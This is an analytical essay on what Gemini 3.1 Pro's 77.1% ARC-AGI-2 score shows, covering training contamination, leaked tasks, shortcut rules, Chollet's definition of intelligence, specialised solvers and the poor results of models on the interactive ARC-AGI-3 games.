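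The model also improved greatly on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. Its Elo rating, as reported by Google, rose from 2439 to 2887. In chess, which also uses Elo ratings, a player with a 448-point lead would be expected to score about 93% against the weaker player. Contest problems suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether a solution works.

These results are good evidence that Google improved the model's reasoning in general, not just its performance on ARC. But the scores on MMMLU and MMMU-Pro hardly changed, which suggests that Google trained the existing model further in reasoning and tool use instead of building a more knowledgeable one. The short time between the two releases is also consistent with this.

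The gain on ARC-AGI-2 is still unusually large. BrowseComp is the only other test in this table on which the new model eliminated more than a third of the old model's failures, and part of that gain may come from better searching. General improvement could have helped more on ARC-AGI-2 than on other tests, because its puzzles require almost no knowledge and a model can check a proposed rule against the examples. But practice on similar puzzles would also have raised the score on this test more than on most others.

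### Practice on puzzles like ARC's

While testing the Gemini 3 models in November 2025, the Foundation found direct evidence of ARC material in Gemini's training. The Foundation's prompt gives the grids as digits and doesn't mention ARC or any colours. Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC uses green for 3 and magenta for 6.

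This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would have only a 1-in-90 chance of guessing both correctly. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the format from rows of digits alone.

But the finding doesn't explain the rise to 77%, because it concerns the November models. Gemini 3 Pro had presumably learned the colour code too, and it scored 31.1%. The code has also been public since 2019, so a model could have learned it from programs and discussions on the web without training on the puzzles. Such training could explain the rise only if Google added a lot more of it between November and February.

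Such practice could raise scores without any leak, because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so testing it on hidden tasks reveals the problem. A reasoning model that has practised on enough similar puzzles can do well on the hidden tasks too, even if it would struggle with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation concludes that test designers will need to make private tasks of a different kind from any public examples.

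Small models provide some evidence of how much practice helps. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model adapted to the puzzles. It scored 24% on the private set, while much larger general models had scored below 5% earlier that year. The team relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, but it also trained the model further on each task's examples during the test, so practice in advance was only part of the reason for the higher score.

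The choice of practice puzzles also matters. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the synthetic training puzzles but kept the network and training schedule the same. The model scored 28.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it trained on variations of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and did clearly better when it trained on variations of ARC-AGI-2's own training tasks. The choice of puzzles affected the ARC-AGI-2 score more than anything else the researchers tested.

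But more practice doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh trained versions of an open model on real ARC tasks and about 192,000 synthetic examples. On a sample of public tasks with 18 test inputs, these versions solved one to three, while the original model solved two. Two other mixtures of real and synthetic tasks led to scores of about 28%.

None of these experiments shows what practice would do for a model as capable as Gemini. Most of the small systems learned to produce answer grids directly, whereas a large reasoning model can learn from written reasoning that led to correct answers. That could help it much more, but Google has published no experiment measuring the difference.

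Practice on ARC-style puzzles and better reasoning training may be impossible to separate. A program can check the answers to ARC puzzles, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Google could have included thousands of them among mathematics and coding problems, and the model might have learned both general habits and the tricks ARC's designers typically use.

### Did the hidden tasks leak?

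Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, which anyone can train on. Its verified semi-private score was 77.1%, 11 points below the 88.1% that Imbue lists for it on the public evaluation set. The two sets were almost equally hard for people. If they were equally hard for the model too, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 40 cases. If Gemini had learned the semi-private tasks themselves, it should have done about as well on them as on the public tasks.

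The gap suggests that Gemini's training data included some of the public tasks or discussions of them. This probably happened late in training, because Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, two months before ARC-AGI-2 came out. Google says it may update its models after the cutoff. The gap far exceeds the three points the Foundation allows for outsiders' submissions, but that limit doesn't apply to models like Gemini.

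This contamination makes the 88.1% less trustworthy than the 77.1%, and it is also evidence against a large leak of the hidden tasks. A leak of a few tasks would be harder to detect, but five leaked tasks could have added at most about four points to the score.

Other evidence also suggests that the ARC tasks didn't leak. Gemini used up to about 27,000 tokens per attempt, far more than it would need to write down a memorized answer. A leak also wouldn't explain its better results in programming contests and web research. The Foundation's zero-retention rule makes deliberate use of the tasks even less likely.

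Comparing public and semi-private scores will become less useful as models approach 100%, because the gap has to shrink even if no tasks have leaked. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved about 95% of the public tasks in July and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. The private set would allow a better check, since its tasks never go to companies' servers. But for the same reason, the Foundation can't use it to test a model like Gemini, which runs only on Google's servers.

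### Have AI companies targeted the test?

The Decoder wrote in November 2025 that labs were "tuning their systems to master ARC's specific logic", but the article doesn't cite anyone at a lab who confirms this. ARC Prize says it "cannot tell" whether companies trained on ARC-like material intentionally.

Google doesn't say in its announcement, model cards or training summary whether it trained Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-like puzzles. Pichai and, as thezvi notes, chief scientist Jeff Dean both highlighted the result, which shows that Google cared about it and had a motive to improve the score. But any company would advertise a score this high, however it was achieved.

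Targeting the test would not necessarily break any rules, since the Foundation publishes tasks to train on. It tries to stop companies from using its hidden tasks to fine-tune their models, and tells them that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. But a company can still measure its progress on the public tasks as often as it likes.

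To find out how much ARC-like practice contributed, Google could train a second version of the model without any grid puzzles and compare the two scores. Outsiders can't do this, because they don't have the model's parameters or training data.

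## Does the score show abstract reasoning?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% is good evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it without a mistake, which is abstract reasoning in the everyday sense. The term can also mean finding the rule that a person would find. The score doesn't show whether the model does this, because the Foundation checks only the answer grid. Chollet had in mind how efficiently a system learns new skills, which a score alone measures poorly.

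### The case for reasoning

Every ARC task has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one task doesn't solve the next. The solver also has to infer the rule from few examples. A typical ARC-AGI-1 task has only three example pairs, according to Chollet and colleagues.

Random guessing has almost no chance of solving a task. The answer to task 00576224, the small tiling puzzle, has 36 cells in four colours. A solver who already knew the grid's size and colours would have about one chance in 5 sextillion (4³⁶) of filling it in correctly at random, compared with one in four for a multiple-choice question with four options.

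Gemini was probably trained on similar puzzles, but training doesn't remove the need to reason. A student who has done a thousand geometry problems still has to work out which theorem applies to the one in the exam. Even Chollet and colleagues, who think AI companies' training data has weakened the test, accept that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems unlike those they have solved before.

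The weak point in this argument is that different rules can produce the same grid. A model may get the right answer by using a pattern that the designer never noticed and that would fail on a slightly different puzzle.

### Do models find the rules that people find?

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to state their rules. Most of the team works at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, who also sits on the ARC Prize Foundation's academic panel. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

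Language models used to do badly on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites an earlier result of 25% for GPT-4, compared with 52% for a program that had won an ARC competition and 91% for people.

Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to return an answer grid and a rule in plain English. The team sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule uses the concept that the designers had in mind, an "unintended" rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the examples. For comparison, the team also sorted rules that people had written in an earlier study.

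One puzzle shows a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but only because of which numbers happen to stand for which colours. Gemini's rule was very similar.

In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, used their colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted every example, but it produced the wrong grid for the test.

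The table gives results at medium reasoning effort, with the models allowed to write and run code. The last column covers only correct answers to puzzles given to models as digits and to people as images.

| | Correct grids, puzzles as digits | Correct grids, puzzles as images | Correct grids with an intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
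| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 91.1% |

So o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was about 9%, excluding the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. When only correct grids with intended rules are counted, people did better, solving about two-thirds of all the puzzles compared with 55% for o3.

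The same data show how often shortcuts still produce a correct test grid. When o3 stated an intended rule, its grid was correct 96% of the time, compared with 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Requiring an exact grid therefore filters out nearly half of the shortcuts.

People's rules also more often contained words such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models' rules more often contained "cell", "row" and "value". The models relied on unintended rules most often in puzzles where one shape seems to lie in front of another. About 71% of their fitting rules for these puzzles were unintended. Few of these rules mentioned depth, and many relied on how densely the cells were packed or where the shapes' bounding boxes crossed.

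The models may still have had the concepts. Across its four test settings with digits, o3 stated an intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, and the three models together did so for 95%. But they weren't consistent. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times each, the stated rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half.

The rule a model gives for a puzzle may not be the one it used to solve it. Beger and colleagues checked whether the grids followed from the stated rules, and they did in more than 90% of the cases examined. The comparison with people is weaker, because people saw colours and the models received digits. People given rows of digits might also sort them by size, and nobody tested this. The team replies that it is challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning, which fails whatever people would do with digits.

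It is unclear how far this applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles may also be harder to solve with a shortcut, which would have to reproduce a larger grid and several combined rules. Beger and colleagues say that the original ARC tasks may resist shortcuts better than ConceptARC does. However, ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts, so a model can submit one answer based on a shortcut and another based on the intended rule.

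An unintended rule can still be fairly abstract, such as sorting values by how often they appear. Beger and colleagues object that such rules are less general, but don't describe them as wrong. For example, changing the colours would break a rule that depends on the colour numbers but not "take the middle one".

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models rely on the colour numbers, replacing the numbers should lower their scores. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2 at medium effort. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so the tiling puzzle's test block of 3 2 over 7 8 would become @ & over ^ ~. Nothing else about the puzzles changed, and a person looking at coloured squares would see no difference. They ran the model on each public evaluation set twice with digits and twice with symbols.

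| Public evaluation set | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the average fell by about 14 points, or 55 of the 400 tasks, which is too many to be due to chance. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell by about 8 points, or only nine or ten tasks. The size of this drop is uncertain because it involves so few tasks and was much larger in one pair of runs than in the other. But it is the larger loss relative to the starting score, about a third of what the model had solved.

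Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits because they trained on ARC tasks. That is plausible, especially as a Gemini 3 model is known to have learned ARC's colour code. But models have also been trained on far more tables of numbers than of punctuation marks, in spreadsheets, code and mathematics, so unfamiliar symbols might make any grid harder to follow, even for a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle. A better test would keep the digits but shuffle them, so that 3 no longer stood for green. The text would look as familiar as before, but anything the model had learned about specific ARC colours would mislead it.

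The team did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro this way. If it also lost a third of its score, it would fall from 77.1% to about 51%, which is still 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro scored with the usual digits. Familiarity with the format is therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump between the two models.

### What Chollet means by intelligence

Chollet set out the idea behind the tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking three things into account:

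- *Priors* are what the system has before it starts to learn, such as a built-in sense of objects.
- *Experience* is what it has learned from since.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the new tasks differ from anything it is prepared for.

The definition is like a fraction, with the skill a system reaches on top and its priors and experience underneath. Skill counts for more if the tasks are very different from the system's experience. Chollet writes that "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". For example, if two people reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, their skill is equal, but by this definition the first is far more intelligent, at least with regard to chess.

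The 77.1% belongs in the numerator of the fraction. The denominator and the generalization difficulty are both unknown because Google hasn't disclosed how many ARC-like puzzles, if any, Gemini saw in training.

For some much weaker systems, the developers have described what the system learned from, which is the information missing here. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random values on every puzzle. It learns from that puzzle alone, by searching for the most compact description of it. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

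| System | What it learned from before or during the test | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle in front of it | 4% |
| Vakde's network | ARC puzzles | 7% |
| NVARC | General pretraining, many synthetic puzzles, and each task's examples | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web pages, code and much else, possibly including many puzzles | 77.1% |

The scores come from different task sets, so small differences mean little. The last column alone is not enough to rank these systems by Chollet's definition. CompressARC might come first in such a ranking, since it had almost no experience. Vakde argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes language models and systems trained on large amounts of synthetic puzzles.

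*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Someone who shares that doubt can reasonably give Gemini more credit, just as a doctor can be good at diagnosis even if it took twenty years to learn.

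### Specialised systems that run offline

The yearly prize competition offers a different kind of evidence because its entrants build systems only for these puzzles. The systems run offline on the private set.

In 2025, 1,455 teams entered the competition. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.0%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.5% and MindsAI with 12.6%, and no other team reached 7%. NVARC and MindsAI both relied on test-time training, in which the network adjusts its parameters to each hidden task's solved examples before it answers. Such systems typically recolour or rotate the few examples to give the network many practice pairs with the same logic.

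Scores were far higher a year later, when four teams passed 85%. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and Tufa Labs came second. Another model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, presumably only on grids, scored 35.7% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is more than Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. The contest's limits narrow down the possibilities somewhat. According to Nguyen and Trinh, an entry has four graphics cards and 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks. That is three minutes per task, about as long as a person takes.

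A model can do a lot of reasoning in three minutes. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, can write about 62,000 tokens per test input within the limits. Judging by its cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro used at most about 53,000 for both attempts in February. So the winning system could contain a general reasoning model, and "specialised" may describe how its developer adapted it more than what it contains. Such a model is not enough by itself, though, since Nguyen and Trinh's own system scored only around 30%.

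Outsiders should be able to learn more about Chen's entry, because ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code. Under its rules, the Grand Prize is awarded for a written explanation that judges grade on six criteria. EconoTimes reports that Chen won the Grand Prize, so the judges evidently found more in the entry than a high score.

These results weaken one argument for Gemini's general ability. If a system built for the puzzles can score 91%, a high score doesn't require the broad intelligence that people associate with the test. Gemini may still have solved the puzzles with the same general skills it uses to write software and answer science questions, but the score can't show whether it did.

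The results also support the test as a measure of generalization, although perhaps only within one family of puzzles. Chen's system had no access to the private tasks, each of which has its own rule, so whatever its methods, it must have inferred new rules correctly about nine times out of ten.

### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot contrasts even more clearly with Gemini because it uses no neural network or training. Case and Danger present it as an experiment in symbolic AI, in which people write the system's knowledge down as code, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each example input into its output. It starts with candidate programs, varies the promising ones and keeps those that do best. Hand-written pattern-matchers for concepts such as movement and counting guide the search.

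A program does well if it is both accurate and simple. In the tiling puzzle, a program that listed all 72 cells of the two example outputs would be perfectly accurate, but long and useless for the test input. "Tile the block three by three and mirror the middle row" gives the same cells and is much shorter. Preferring the shorter program favours rules that carry over to new inputs, which is one reasonable account of abstraction.

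AlexNot scored 13.3% on the public evaluation set, or 16 of 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than with NVARC. Combined with NVARC's system, AlexNot scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.0%, so AlexNot probably solved some puzzles that NVARC's neural network could not, although the two scores come from different hidden sets.

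Anyone can read AlexNot's programs and see which rule it used, whereas outsiders have only Gemini's answer and whatever explanation it writes. AlexNot's transparency doesn't make it better at abstract reasoning, though, because Case and Danger supplied its basic concepts. In Chollet's terms, they gave it strong priors and no experience. Gemini had to learn its concepts from data, which may be more impressive even if it took far more computing.

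### Stronger and weaker readings

When NVIDIA announced its win in 2025, it wrote that many in the field treat the competition as a "real-time pulse check" on progress toward artificial general intelligence. Faisal describes ARC as a measure of general reasoning rather than memorised knowledge. NVIDIA's description fits its own entry poorly, because the entry was a small model adapted to one kind of puzzle, and it beat general models that could do far more.

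Case and Danger describe the test's purpose as detecting the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, and call it a popular misconception that it was meant to show whether general intelligence has arrived. In their view, solving ARC is necessary for general intelligence but nowhere near sufficient. Chollet and colleagues also saw a large gap remaining in January 2026, when they acknowledged the progress of reasoning models but wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". They argued that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and can check their answers, whereas people's reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

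Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a month later, and its score is compatible with that argument. ARC puzzles let a solver check every proposed rule, and by 2026 there was plenty of ARC material to learn from. But the argument is hard to refute with any ARC-AGI-2 score, because a critic can always attribute a higher score to better knowledge of the puzzles. Refuting it would take a high score from a model whose training data demonstrably contained nothing similar.

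The claim that solving ARC is necessary also needs qualifying. When Beger and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the ConceptARC puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. Models in the study often misjudged the size of the grid. Scores can therefore understate a model's abstract reasoning as well as exaggerate it.

The most sceptical reading is that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of general intelligence, raises this concern because the test is so closely tied to that class. The Decoder reports a similar objection to software from the startup Poetiq, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score. An observer said the method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real-world problems. Poetiq replied that the solver was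 specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

The narrowest of these readings goes too far for Gemini, because the model also improved at programming contests and web research. But those tests don't isolate abstract reasoning either, and they don't require a model to work out its goal. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require this either, and it gives the solver all the evidence at the start.

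## Did the ability carry over to puzzles that have to be explored?

In March 2026, a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3. These are small games without stated rules or goals, so the player has to experiment to find out what to do. Gemini scored 0.37%. The Foundation's test setup made the games harder for language models, but this probably explains only part of the low score.

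### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels that build on one another, and the designers made the first one easy so that players can learn the controls.

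The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but doesn't explain how. In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player which key turns the bucket, or that the pattern is the target.

The designers wanted to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning. ARC-AGI-2 mainly tests the second.

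A player solves a game by completing every level the first time they play it. The Foundation tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved it. So, as with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games describes the group rather than each player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

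### How the score compares a model's moves with people's

The Foundation counts how many actions a model takes to complete a level, but not how long it thinks. It compares this number with a human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed the level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which helps to offset slower levels. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

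Suppose a model completes three of the five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 11% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 1.83 ÷ 15, or about 12%, for this game. Its final score is the average over all games. The paper's formula uses five levels, but the public games have between six and ten, so the first level counts for even less.

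In a forum post, momom2 objects that this formula lowers scores so steeply for any performance below the human level that it comes close to a pass-or-fail measure. That is partly true, since a model that takes twice as many actions as people loses three-quarters of the score. But the formula can't by itself produce scores below 1%. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a model that completed every level at that pace would still score 4%. The models tested in March must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

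### Why the launch scores changed in April

At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%. A version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April gives different scores. Buntz (2026) repeats the new figure for Opus 4.6 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

| Model | Launch, March 2026 | Revised, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
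| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |

The most likely reason is that ARC Prize changed the scoring rules on 14 April (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). The baseline for each level had been the second-best human result. ARC Prize replaced it with the median because a lucky early choice could decide who did best. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The median player needs more actions than the second-best, so the same run by a model now earns a higher score. If the median is 41% higher, the score for a level doubles, because 1.41² is about 2. Opus 4.6 could therefore have gone from 0.25% to 0.50% without playing any better.

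This change can't lower a score, yet GPT-5.4's fell. All the revised scores end in zero, so ARC Prize may have dropped the second decimal. If so, GPT-5.4 could have scored up to 0.29%. ARC Prize also updated 15 of the public games on the same day, and it may have run the models again. Opus 4.6 moved from last of the three to first, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

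Gemini's score of 0.40% across 55 games is equivalent to 22% on a single game. If each game had five levels, Gemini could have earned this score by completing the first level of about three games as efficiently as a person, and no levels in the rest.

The Decoder points out that scores on ARC-AGI-3 cannot be compared with scores on the earlier tests, because the tests measure different things. Gemini can still be compared with people on each test. The average participant scored between 60% and 66% on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI later estimated that the average person scored 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Gemini scored higher than the average person on ARC-AGI-2, but its score on the games was less than a hundredth of the human average.

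### Where models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from two slightly newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that made the model describe its thinking.

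The most common error was to identify what an action did but not its purpose. In cd82, the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 took the game ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

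The models sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions based on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

These errors support both obvious explanations for Gemini's low score. One is that models had learned a narrow skill on static puzzles and reasoned badly elsewhere. Opus 4.7's trouble in cd82 fits this, because the model found the relevant facts within six moves but failed to apply them.

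The other explanation is that the test setup deprived models of their memory. GPT-5.5's play in ar25, a game about mirrored movement, fits this better. The model identified the mirror effect but kept going back to other ideas, including Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had difficulty settling on a theory. But OpenAI soon found that its models had been losing their earlier reasoning after every move, which would lead to much the same behavior.

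### How much did memory matter?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That was a record at the time, and according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the model was the first verified frontier model to solve one of the games. But OpenAI found the score puzzlingly low for a model that had beaten a full-length Pokémon game, and on 29 July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

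OpenAI found two problems in the Foundation's harness, the software that connected the model to the games. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 pictures at once. Some attempts ran much longer. Opus 4.7 was still on the second level of the game ar25 at move 227.

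OpenAI then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder reported that this beat the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, the leader at the time. But OpenAI's figure was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the semi-private ones. The Foundation has given contradictory accounts of how the sets differ. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description. OpenAI's comparison therefore probably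 overstated its model's lead.

ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that every company's model should play under the same conditions, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need software made for a particular task. Chollet accepted general settings like OpenAI's but ruled out harnesses built for the test.

The Foundation supports its caution with an experiment on Opus 4.6, released at about the same time as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run code to search its own history. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on the game bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness made for known games doesn't help with new ones.

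That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers who built the harnesses had worked with three other games and had no access to tr87, so the harnesses did help with at least one new game. Difficulty may also explain the failure on bp35, which only two of 14 people solved, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The result on tr87 shows that a model of Gemini's generation could play at least some of these games well with help.

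By September, the Foundation was reporting results with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it writes to itself. The "Provider Adapter" uses a company's own methods for preserving reasoning and condensing history. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. According to ARC Prize, the adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 instead of $26,098.

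Even the cheaper run cost about $340 per game. The Foundation had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, Gemini had cost about as much as a person would.

### What this implies about Gemini 3.1 Pro

Astra's 62.7% suggests that the standard harness was a handicap but not the main reason for Gemini's failure. A model could make up for much of the lost memory by taking good notes. Astra used shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. Gemini had a similar opportunity in March, because the prompt told models that their whole reply would be carried over to the next turn.

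If better memory had tripled Gemini's score, as it did GPT-5.6's, the score would still have been only 1.2%. This is a crude estimate, since the gain from a different setup can be much larger. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from zero to nearly full marks on one game. A run of Gemini 3.1 Pro with its reasoning preserved would show how much the setup lowered its score, but none seems to have been published.

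Exploration was probably a separate weakness. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, Tufa Labs won with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying many actions guided by those predictions. The full test used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, this simple method made progress on this kind of puzzle, while far more capable language models later made almost none.

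The 77.1% therefore reflected a narrower skill than the "core reasoning" in Google's announcement. Gemini could find a rule from examples chosen to reveal it, but it had not shown that it could gather the evidence itself, decide what to aim for and keep track of what it had learned. That doesn't make the ARC-AGI-2 result false, since the benchmark didn't require any of these abilities.

### How later models did on both tests

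Results for later models also show that the two tests measure different abilities. ARC Prize's table includes 19 entries dated between July and November 2026 that have scores on both tests. Some are below, with Gemini 3.1 Pro added for comparison.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
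| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Eight of the 19 entries scored below 80% on ARC-AGI-2, and none of these scored much above 10% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The other eleven scored from 2.55% to 100% on the games. Models that play the games well therefore tend to be good at static puzzles too, but the reverse isn't always true. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, were two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

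The table doesn't name the harness used for each score. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the adapter, and some of the other high scores may too. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because their scores date from July, before the Foundation introduced the adapter. Opus 5 scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but almost four times as high on the games. However, the dispute over OpenAI's settings suggests that the harness may have hurt GPT-5.6 more.

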